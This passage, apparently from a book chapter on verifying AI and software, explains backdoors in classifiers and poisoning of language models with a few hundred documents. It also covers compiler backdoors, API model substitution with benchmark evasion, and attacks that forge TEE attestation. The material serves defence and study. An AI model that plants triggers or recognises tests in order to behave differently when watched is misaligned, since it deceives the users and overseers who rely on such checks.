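A trainer can also corrupt a program on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan program. The firm plants a backdoor, so that a small change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. It then sells guaranteed approval to applicants. The program still reaches the promised accuracy in the bank's tests, because ordinary applications don't trigger the backdoor.

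Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable, in two different senses. Their first construction works on any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) and uses digital signatures. A hidden step treats part of each application as a signature on the rest, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only the firm has the private key, so nobody else can feasibly produce an application that sets off the backdoor, even after seeing several that do. Even if the bank could test the clean and altered programs side by side, it could not feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures. However, it doesn't cover a bank that can look inside the program, where an engineer might notice the signature check.

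The second construction is undetectable even to a bank that examines every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simpler learning method called random Fourier features, in which the program measures its inputs in randomly chosen ways and learns how much weight to give each measurement. The firm runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but secretly replaces the random numbers with specially prepared ones. To detect the swap, the bank would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for small neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Their work proves that such backdoors can exist, but they did not extend this stronger guarantee to the deep networks used in cars and chatbots.

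They also consider how the bank could protect itself without detecting anything:

- It could demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the training procedure correctly. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers or have several parties generate them together. This works if the firm provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise in designing the training.
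- It could train the program a little further itself, in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. The signature-based backdoor can survive this.
- It could add random noise to each application before the program reads it. This can defeat a backdoor that relies on small changes, but the bank must know how small they are. A firm that knows the bank's noise level can plan for it, and too much noise ruins the program's ordinary answers.

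### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without running its training, because these models learn largely from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The 2025 study came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

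The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

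Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity (roughly, the unpredictability) of the models' writing with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on models of every size tested with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

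Gibberish is fairly harmless, but a smaller experiment came closer to a dangerous result. Souly and colleagues further trained a finished chatbot model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. In another test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The study doesn't establish that 250 documents are enough for models much larger than 13 billion weights, but the lack of any trend across a twentyfold range of model sizes is a reason for concern.

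In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) identifies an advantage for defenders against this kind of attack when the trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, that is, through which inputs come with the malicious response. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has in effect learned the trigger condition from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the condition too. A condition that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but had a trigger condition the defender could not learn.

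This argument covers reconstructing a trigger but not detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and someone who suspects nothing won't have any. The result also doesn't apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the signature check or the random numbers rather than through labels. The bank's best protection against those is still to control how the training is done.

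### Intent formalization

When an AI model writes conventional code, it might also supply a proof, as Omohundro suggested for hardware designs. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel likewise urges people to demand proofs of what AI systems build. He co-founded a start-up in this field, but acknowledges that proofs have limits. For example, a proof can't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because there is no program to prove anything about.

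Someone still has to supply the specification, and Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes that the AI model draft it. The paper defines intent formalization as automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. The user describes a task in ordinary language, the model proposes a specification, and the user confirms or corrects it. The model can then write code and, if the specification is suitable, a proof that the code satisfies it.

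Even a very short request may need a specification before any code is written. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model that goes straight to code picks one meaning, and the user may never notice. A specification makes the choice visible. It can be as simple as one example of an input with its correct output, which is easy to understand but, as in training, leaves the correct output for most inputs unspecified. It can also be as complete as a logical formula that covers every possible list, though formulas are harder to read.

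TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and others developed, finds the most useful examples to ask about by having a model write several candidate programs and searching for inputs on which they disagree. Suppose a developer asks for the shared elements of two lists. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some candidates return [2, 2] and others return [2]. TiCoder asks whether [2, 2] is right, and if the developer answers no, it discards the candidates that keep repeats. A picture of a crossing guard could be used in the same way to choose between detectors A and B.

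When a description omits part of the user's intent, such as the unwritten reason for stopping at a stop sign, only the user can notice the omission. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that comparing the description with the specification won't reveal it.

### How well AI models prove their code

Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Scores have risen very quickly, but the benchmarks differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. The vericoding benchmark provides a specification, and the model must write the code and proof. One part of it comes from Verina, a collection of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that nine models together solved 25.4% of that part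 in the original evaluation. By March 2026, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported raising scores on Verina from 15% to 55% with small computing budgets.

*VeriContest*, published in May 2026, consists of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in the language Rust, with specifications, code and proofs scored separately. The strongest model wrote correct code from a description for 97.51% of the problems, but a correct specification for only 57.16%. When given both the specification and the code, it produced a proof for 13.82%. It completed the entire task, from description to proof, for 6.76%.

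Proof stopped being the main obstacle within months. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported proofs for all 1,007 problems in the benchmark in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They restated the specifications and code in Lean and gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to three hours for each theorem. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. They were testing their own company's product, and their result isn't directly comparable with the original score, which was based on only one attempt in a different proof language. But they also ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's protocol on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it proved all but one. This suggests that the improvement came partly from better models, not only from the change of tool.

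Larger programs are still difficult for AI agents. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write collections of connected modules and prove them correct. The best system in August fully solved 27 of the 43 collections. It met over 80% of the individual specifications, but often failed to find the facts that several modules had to share, or to keep the collection consistent.

The specifications in these tests can be wrong too. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which the AI model writes a separate specification and must tie its proof to that specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof, even though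 its answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is wrong.

### Can people spot a wrong specification?

Intent formalization relies on a person to reject a bad draft. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid and decided whether each one guaranteed a win for the blue team, allowed plans that could lose, or was impossible to satisfy. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

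Participants were usually right when a specification was sound but usually wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the specification allowed. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a teaching method called active learning. It made no significant difference, and overall accuracy was 65%.

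These were volunteers with an unfamiliar game and little at stake, so professionals might do better with a system they know. But experts make such mistakes as well. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 problems, each with a reference specification that the benchmark's creators wrote by hand. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents work through the benchmark and report any faults. The agents found arguable errors in 80 specifications, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. For 13 other problems, the model's specification differed from the reference because the description had more than one reasonable reading.

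This audit suggests that AI models can help to check specifications as well as write them. Simpler automatic checks can help too, such as altering a correct output and testing whether the specification rejects the altered version. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had rated as strong, for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats, but an empty list always satisfies those conditions. Deleting an element from a correct answer exposes the gap. But no automatic check can decide which of two reasonable readings a user intended.

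Concrete examples may be easier for that user to judge than formulas. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small, used short benchmark problems, and tested judgements of code rather than of complete specifications. TiCoder also finds its questions by looking for disagreements among the candidate programs. If every candidate detector looked for a post, they would not disagree about the crossing guard, so TiCoder would not ask about it.

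## Knowing which program is running

Even if a carmaker's driving program meets a specification that everyone accepts, the car can still run a different program. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, a file of machine instructions that almost nobody reads. The carmaker signs the executable and sends it to the car, whose computer loads it into memory and runs it. Reviewers usually look only at the source code, so someone who interferes at a later stage can change how the car drives without changing anything the reviewers see.

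### Thompson's compiler

The compiler is an attractive target because every program passes through it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had tampered with the compiler for C, the main language of the Unix operating system.

He began with a harmless example. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version of the compiler translates the next one. Suppose its programmers want to let people write \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They put the number 11 into the compiler's source code, compile it and install the result. The installed compiler can now translate \v, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new executable inherits it from the one before.

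Thompson used the same inheritance to hide a backdoor:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password known to him as well as the user's own.
2. He added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new executable.
3. He compiled the altered source and installed the result as the official compiler.
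4. He removed both changes from the source.

Anyone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source would not help, because the installed executable would reinsert both changes. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have attacked other tools that handle programs, or a processor's microcode, where a change would be even harder to find.

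Thompson tried the attack on real users, according to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Wheeler is a computer scientist who has spent years on defences against the attack. Thompson got the compiler into use in another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, but a bug made it grow by one byte each time it recompiled itself. The group noticed the extra bytes, a clue that a more careful attacker would not leave, and experimented until the self-copying stopped working. Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

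Cruder attacks on programming tools have reached the public. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps. The counterfeit copy added malicious code to apps whose source code was clean. According to Wheeler, the security company FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 apps.

### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson's attack relies on the victim having only one compiler. Henry Spencer suggested in 1998 that a second compiler could expose it. Wheeler, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a conference paper from 2005, worked the idea out in detail and tested it. Call the suspect executable A, and call a compiler from an unrelated project T. The procedure is:

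1. Compile A's source code with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the later comparison would be useless, and someone must first find out why.
2. Compile A's source code with T. This produces a new compiler, B.
3. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. This produces another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will not look like A, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same machine instructions. But if T works properly, B does what A's source code specifies. If A does too, A and B behave identically, so they must produce the same executable from the same source. C should therefore be an exact copy of A.

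Now suppose that A contains Thompson's changes. Its source code doesn't contain them, so B, which T compiles, shouldn't contain them, and neither should C, which B compiles. A then has extra instructions that C lacks, so the comparison fails. A can't interfere because nobody runs it in steps 2 and 3.

T can contain backdoors, as long as none of them reacts to A's source code by inserting the same changes as A. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, and the defender can choose T after the attack. An old compiler is a good choice, since its developers could hardly have prepared for a compiler that didn't exist yet. But the defender has to be sure that the copy itself is old, so the original disks are better than a download.

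The method also requires that T interpret A's source code as A does, that the compilation settings match, and that A's source describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The computer that runs the comparison is also part of the trusted base. A match shows only that A contains nothing that is missing from its source code. A backdoor written openly in the source would pass, though a reviewer might find it.

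Wheeler first tried the method on a small C compiler, with the widely used GCC as T. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his 2009 dissertation, added a formal proof and tests on four compilers, including GCC and a Lisp compiler he had deliberately corrupted. Developers later applied the method to GNU Mes, a compiler intended as a starting point for rebuilding an operating system from source, and got identical executables on three versions of Linux. Wheeler welcomes this but finds the evidence limited, because all three used some version of GCC and shared many other components.

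Hardware is harder to verify than software. Comparing two files is easy, but there is no comparably simple test that two chips are identical. Chip designers may also be unable to find out what a chip should contain, because suppliers of parts of the design often forbid them to inspect those parts.

### Reproducible builds

Even a sound compiler doesn't guarantee that a published executable came from the published source. An intruder might add code on a company's build server, the computer that compiles the program and packages it for release. Attackers did this to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and its customers received a backdoor in an official update.

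A build is reproducible if the same source code, compiled in the same software environment, gives exactly the same executable on any machine at any time. This is the definition in *Lila* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring such builds. The developer publishes the source, a description of the environment and the executable. Other people compile the source on their own machines and compare the hash of their executable with that of the published one. If an intruder on the developer's build server alters the published executable, the hashes will differ, because the intruder can't change the results on everyone else's machines.

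Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ in ways that don't affect what the program does. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* lists time stamps, identification numbers created during the build, and the order in which the disk supplied the files. Each of these changes the hash, so the person checking has to work out whether the difference is harmless.

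Removing these differences across a whole operating system takes years. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, announced in May 2026 that it must now ship reproducible packages. According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), its software stops a package from moving towards the next release if it is new and others can't reproduce it, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. It's FOSS reported that 23,731 (98.29%) of the packages that run on any processor passed the check and 414 failed. In *Re*, a follow-up message from the release team, Gevers (2026) said that there would be exceptions and that developers could apply for them.

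These checks help users only if somebody runs them. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist, and that package managers and app stores would also have to warn users about a mismatch or block the file. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes one such verifier and adds that the software running on verifiers should itself be reproducible, a problem that is still unsolved.

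Reproducible builds don't detect Thompson's attack. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they all get the same corrupted executable and the hashes match. Diverse double-compiling can detect the attack, but it needs reproducible results for its own comparison, so the two methods work best together.

Carmakers seldom publish their source code, but both checks are still possible. Wheeler suggests that an organisation many people trust, such as a government agency, could examine the source in confidence and publish only the hashes. The car could then compare each update's hash with the published one before installing the update. This would establish that the car has the approved program, but that program may have been written to deceive the people who test it.

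### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that cheated emissions tests in about 482,000 diesel cars. Official tests were done in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

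Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory ran the same software as its cars on the road, so the software hashes would have matched. Computational integrity also held, because the software ran exactly as its programmers had written it. But the software had two modes of behaviour, and the tests had measured only one. Volkswagen had not told the regulators about the other.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. An inspector with the source code might have found the deception sooner. Without the source, the best defence is to test under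 conditions that the program can't distinguish from normal use.

### Testing which AI model is answering

Customers of an AI company can rarely inspect even an executable. They send text to the company's API, a connection through which programs use the model over a network, and receive text in return. The company might save money by answering with a smaller model than the one they paid for, or by quantizing the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. Quantization changes some of the model's answers.

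*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks whether an API is serving the advertised model by comparing two samples of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each because a model's answers vary. If a statistical test shows that answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, by more than chance would explain, the API is probably serving something else.

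Gao and colleagues tried candidate tests on a million answers from five models. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their best test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the kinds of alteration they tried. They then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a service might have quantized the model openly or set it up differently by mistake. These models are now old, but later work still uses the method.

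A provider can make detection much harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose that, when asked to toss an imaginary coin, the advertised model answers "heads" 70% of the time and the cheaper model 50%. The tester knows the 70% figure and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the cheaper model answers every request, the tester needs about 35 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. If it answers one request in ten, heads comes up 68% of the time, and the tester needs about 3,300 answers for the same chance. Quantization is also hard to detect, because it may shift the model's answers only slightly.

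*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) analysed both of these strategies and benchmark evasion, in which the provider recognises a known test and answers it with the real model, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. It found that tests based only on the text of the answers have serious weaknesses against subtle or adaptive substitutions. Testers do better if they can see the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, but many services don't disclose them, and a provider can withhold them to avoid scrutiny.

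Two studies from 2026 examine the resale market, where customers have even less reason to assume that they are getting the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One of its checks applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight combinations of model and settings from three providers, using four sets of questions and a 5% false-alarm rate. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The study warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

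*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses partial substitution. Its benchmark has 16 models from ten families, with swaps between and within families. Besides testing for a full swap, it tries to identify the substitute and estimate what share of requests goes to it. That estimate is useful to a customer who wants a refund, but it assumes that the relay treats the tester's requests like everyone else's.

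Each of these tests also needs a trustworthy sample for comparison. Anyone can run an open model such as Llama and collect one. For a closed model, the only source is usually the company's own API. If the company replaces the model described in its safety report with a cheaper one, the official and resold versions may match perfectly, and the tests could miss the replacement.

### How a trusted execution environment identifies a program

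With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor gives the user a signed statement about what it has loaded, so the user doesn't have to infer the program from its answers. The process has four steps.

The processor isolates the program by encrypting its memory and preventing other software from reading or changing it. That includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one cloud server. Intel's older SGX protects a selected part of an application, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server chips, partly because TDX can protect existing programs without extensive changes. Intel did not give security as a reason.

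**Measurement.** As the program loads, the processor or its trusted firmware computes a hash of the program's initial contents, which engineers call a measurement.

**Attestation.** The user sends a fresh random number, and the TEE returns a report that contains this number, the measurement and a public key for the program inside. The chip signs the report with a secret key that only genuine chips should hold. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

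Before sending any data, the user's device confirms that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the firmware is up to date, and that the measurement matches the expected value. It then encrypts the data so that only the holder of the program's private key can read it.

The user still has to learn which measurement to expect, because a hash alone doesn't identify the program. If the cloud company supplies the expected value, the check shows only that the measurement matches the company's own claim. Reproducible builds solve this problem by letting an independent reviewer compile the published source, compute the measurement and tell users which value to expect.

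An AI model's weights often sit in a separate file, which the program reads after it has started. In that case, the measurement identifies the program but not the model. The program must therefore either contain the hash of the approved weights and refuse to load any others, or include the hash of the loaded weights in its report.

Large models run mainly on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once, and Nvidia sells GPUs with similar protection. The slowdown can be small, and Allen and colleagues cite an overhead of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion weights. Much of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, so the delay matters less when the GPU does a lot of calculation for each transfer. A program that constantly moves data back and forth could slow down more.

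The check before sending can also fail when every component works as designed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research on diversion attacks led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The user's device checks a genuine report from a sound server, but an attacker redirects the connection, and the device encrypts its data for a different machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affected systems in use, including Meta's for processing WhatsApp messages with AI. An internet standards group is now using formal verification as it drafts new rules for these connections.

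### Attacks on the hardware

TEEs are supposed to protect users even from the company that owns the server. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed in October 2025 that an attacker with physical access to the server could defeat this protection. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and worked out secret keys from it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the attack worked against both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In some cases the attack extracted the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

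A stolen attestation key is worse than one stolen conversation because its holder can sign a report for any program on any computer, and the user's device will accept the report as coming from a genuine chip. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a report with a meaningless measurement that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's protection, so that an AI program could run on an unprotected GPU while appearing to run on a protected one.

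Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, which means it doesn't claim to prevent them. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, according to a forum post.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another physical attack in September 2026. The processors encrypt the data in memory but don't check that the data are the latest version, so an attacker can make some updates disappear and the processor keeps using the old data. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to make a virtual machine with a backdoor report the measurement of a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* says the equipment costs under $200 and a simple software patch is not feasible. Intel and AMD again said the attack falls outside their threat models, the lists of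 attacks their products are meant to resist.

The manufacturers are right that they never promised to stop such attacks, and an intruder can't carry them out over the internet. But the exclusion matters a lot to customers who bought the protection because they didn't trust the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the attacker needs only brief physical access to the machine, once. A technician could have that access, someone could tamper with the hardware during delivery, or a government could force the company to let it in.

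Other attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no physical access, and AMD has issued updates for some of them. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that lets whoever controls the server interfere with a protected program while it runs. The measurement would not reveal this, because it records only what the processor loaded at the start. AMD released fixes in July and October 2025, with more due in April 2026 for some specialised processors. The researchers advised operators to turn off hyperthreading, a feature that lets two tasks share a processor core, for especially sensitive work.

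In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw affecting AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it let a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates. Later that year, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more attacks on SEV-SNP, one of which could also forge reports.

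When a firmware update fixes a flaw, users can protect themselves by rejecting reports from machines with older firmware. No firmware update fixes TEE.fail or DDRop, so users depend on the data centre's physical security. If someone has stolen an attestation key, even that security may not help, because the report could have come from a computer somewhere else.

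## Inputs from sensors

A program can follow its specification exactly and still produce a dangerous output if a sensor gives it a false reading. This happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people.

### One sensor at a time

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures this angle with two sensors, one on each side of the nose. Each sensor has a small vane that turns with the airflow.

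Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), published by the US aviation regulator, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow during some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall. Boeing corrected the feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack was high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

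Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. From the take-off run to the end of the recording, its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The left sensor was a replacement with an undetected calibration error from an earlier repair.

On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, both sensors worked normally during the take-off run. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), the left reading then jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right never exceeded 15.3 degrees. According to the Seattle Times, a plane typically risks stalling before it reaches 20 degrees, and 74.5 is far above any conceivable angle.

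The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. Ethiopia's final report attributed the failure to electrical problems, but Flightradar24 quotes the NTSB's reply that the evidence doesn't support this. MCAS received the same false reading in either case.

The aircraft checked its sensors for electrical faults, such as a broken circuit. A bent vane or a bad calibration leaves the circuit intact, so the unit that processes the readings labels them "valid" and passes them on. The FAA calls such readings "valid erroneous" data.

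The Ethiopian flight recorder shows how MCAS responded. On the scale for the stabilizer's position, a lower number means more nose-down:

1. At 05:40:00, MCAS began a nine-second command that moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units.
2. The pilots used electric switches to bring it up to 2.4. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS moved it down again, to 0.4.
3. The pilots raised it to 2.3 and cut off the stabilizer's motor. A third automatic command, at 05:40:41, therefore had no effect.
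4. For about two and a half minutes the pilots pulled back on their columns to keep the nose up. The first officer tried to adjust the stabilizer manually and reported that it wasn't working.
5. At 05:43:11 the electric switches moved the stabilizer slightly, so the motor evidently had power again. Nine seconds later MCAS began to move it from 2.3 to 1.0. The nose dropped, eventually to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the recording ended less than half a minute after that last command began.

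MCAS repeated its commands by design. When a pilot released the electric switch, the software reset, and if the reading was still high, it issued another command five seconds later. It also did not account for how far the stabilizer had already moved, so the commands could add up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the column alone. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's final report, which gives these repeated commands as the most probable cause of the crash.

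Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting off the motor in time. A Lion Air crew had done so in the same aircraft on the flight before the accident and landed safely, but The Independent reports that a third pilot, travelling on the flight deck as a passenger, helped them. The FAA at first concluded from this flight that an average crew with no warning could sort out the problem. One landing with a third pilot's help was weak evidence that two pilots could cope. The Independent also quotes Indonesian investigators, who found that the manuals and training contained no information about MCAS, which made the fault hard to diagnose. The Ethiopian crash happened four months after the Lion Air accident.

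### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash and approved Boeing's changes in November 2020. The most important change is that MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this check would probably have stopped MCAS on both.

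Boeing chose a limit of 5.5 degrees because working sensors can disagree slightly, due to their tolerances and to different airflow on the two sides of the nose. A much lower limit would switch MCAS off needlessly, and a much higher one would let larger errors through.

When the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result is 5 degrees and the right sensor reads 6. If the left reading swings between 3 and 9, the result stays between 5 and 6. This limits the effect of a sensor that oscillates by a few degrees.

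Other changes limit the damage if a false reading still reaches MCAS. MCAS can issue only one command each time the angle becomes high, and that command can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees. MCAS must also stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The alert that the sensors disagree used to work only on aircraft with an optional gauge, but now works on all of them.

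With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong. Boeing could design the software to switch MCAS off when this happens because the aircraft doesn't normally fly in the conditions that MCAS is for. MCAS still relies on a single sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the limit of one command would contain it. That limit is probably the better safeguard, since it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often sensors fail.

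### Stickers on stop signs

Sensor input can be wrong because of an accident, such as a bird strike, or because an attacker has chosen what the sensor detects. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give the wrong answer, often in a way that wouldn't mislead a person. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that this works on real objects by using stickers on stop signs to make an image classifier misread them.

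Most later research also used academic models, not the systems in commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. They don't name the cars.

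The researchers focused on attacks that hide a sign from the car, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Because carmakers keep their software secret, the team designed the stickers to fool publicly available models and then tried them on the cars. They had first reproduced three published attacks on academic models. Their versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers, so errors in reproducing the attacks are unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

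Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, academic model and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, including one whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20% when the attack was transferred to a new model. A particular car can therefore be vulnerable even though the average success rate is low. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign, which is not the same as a driverless car failing to stop.

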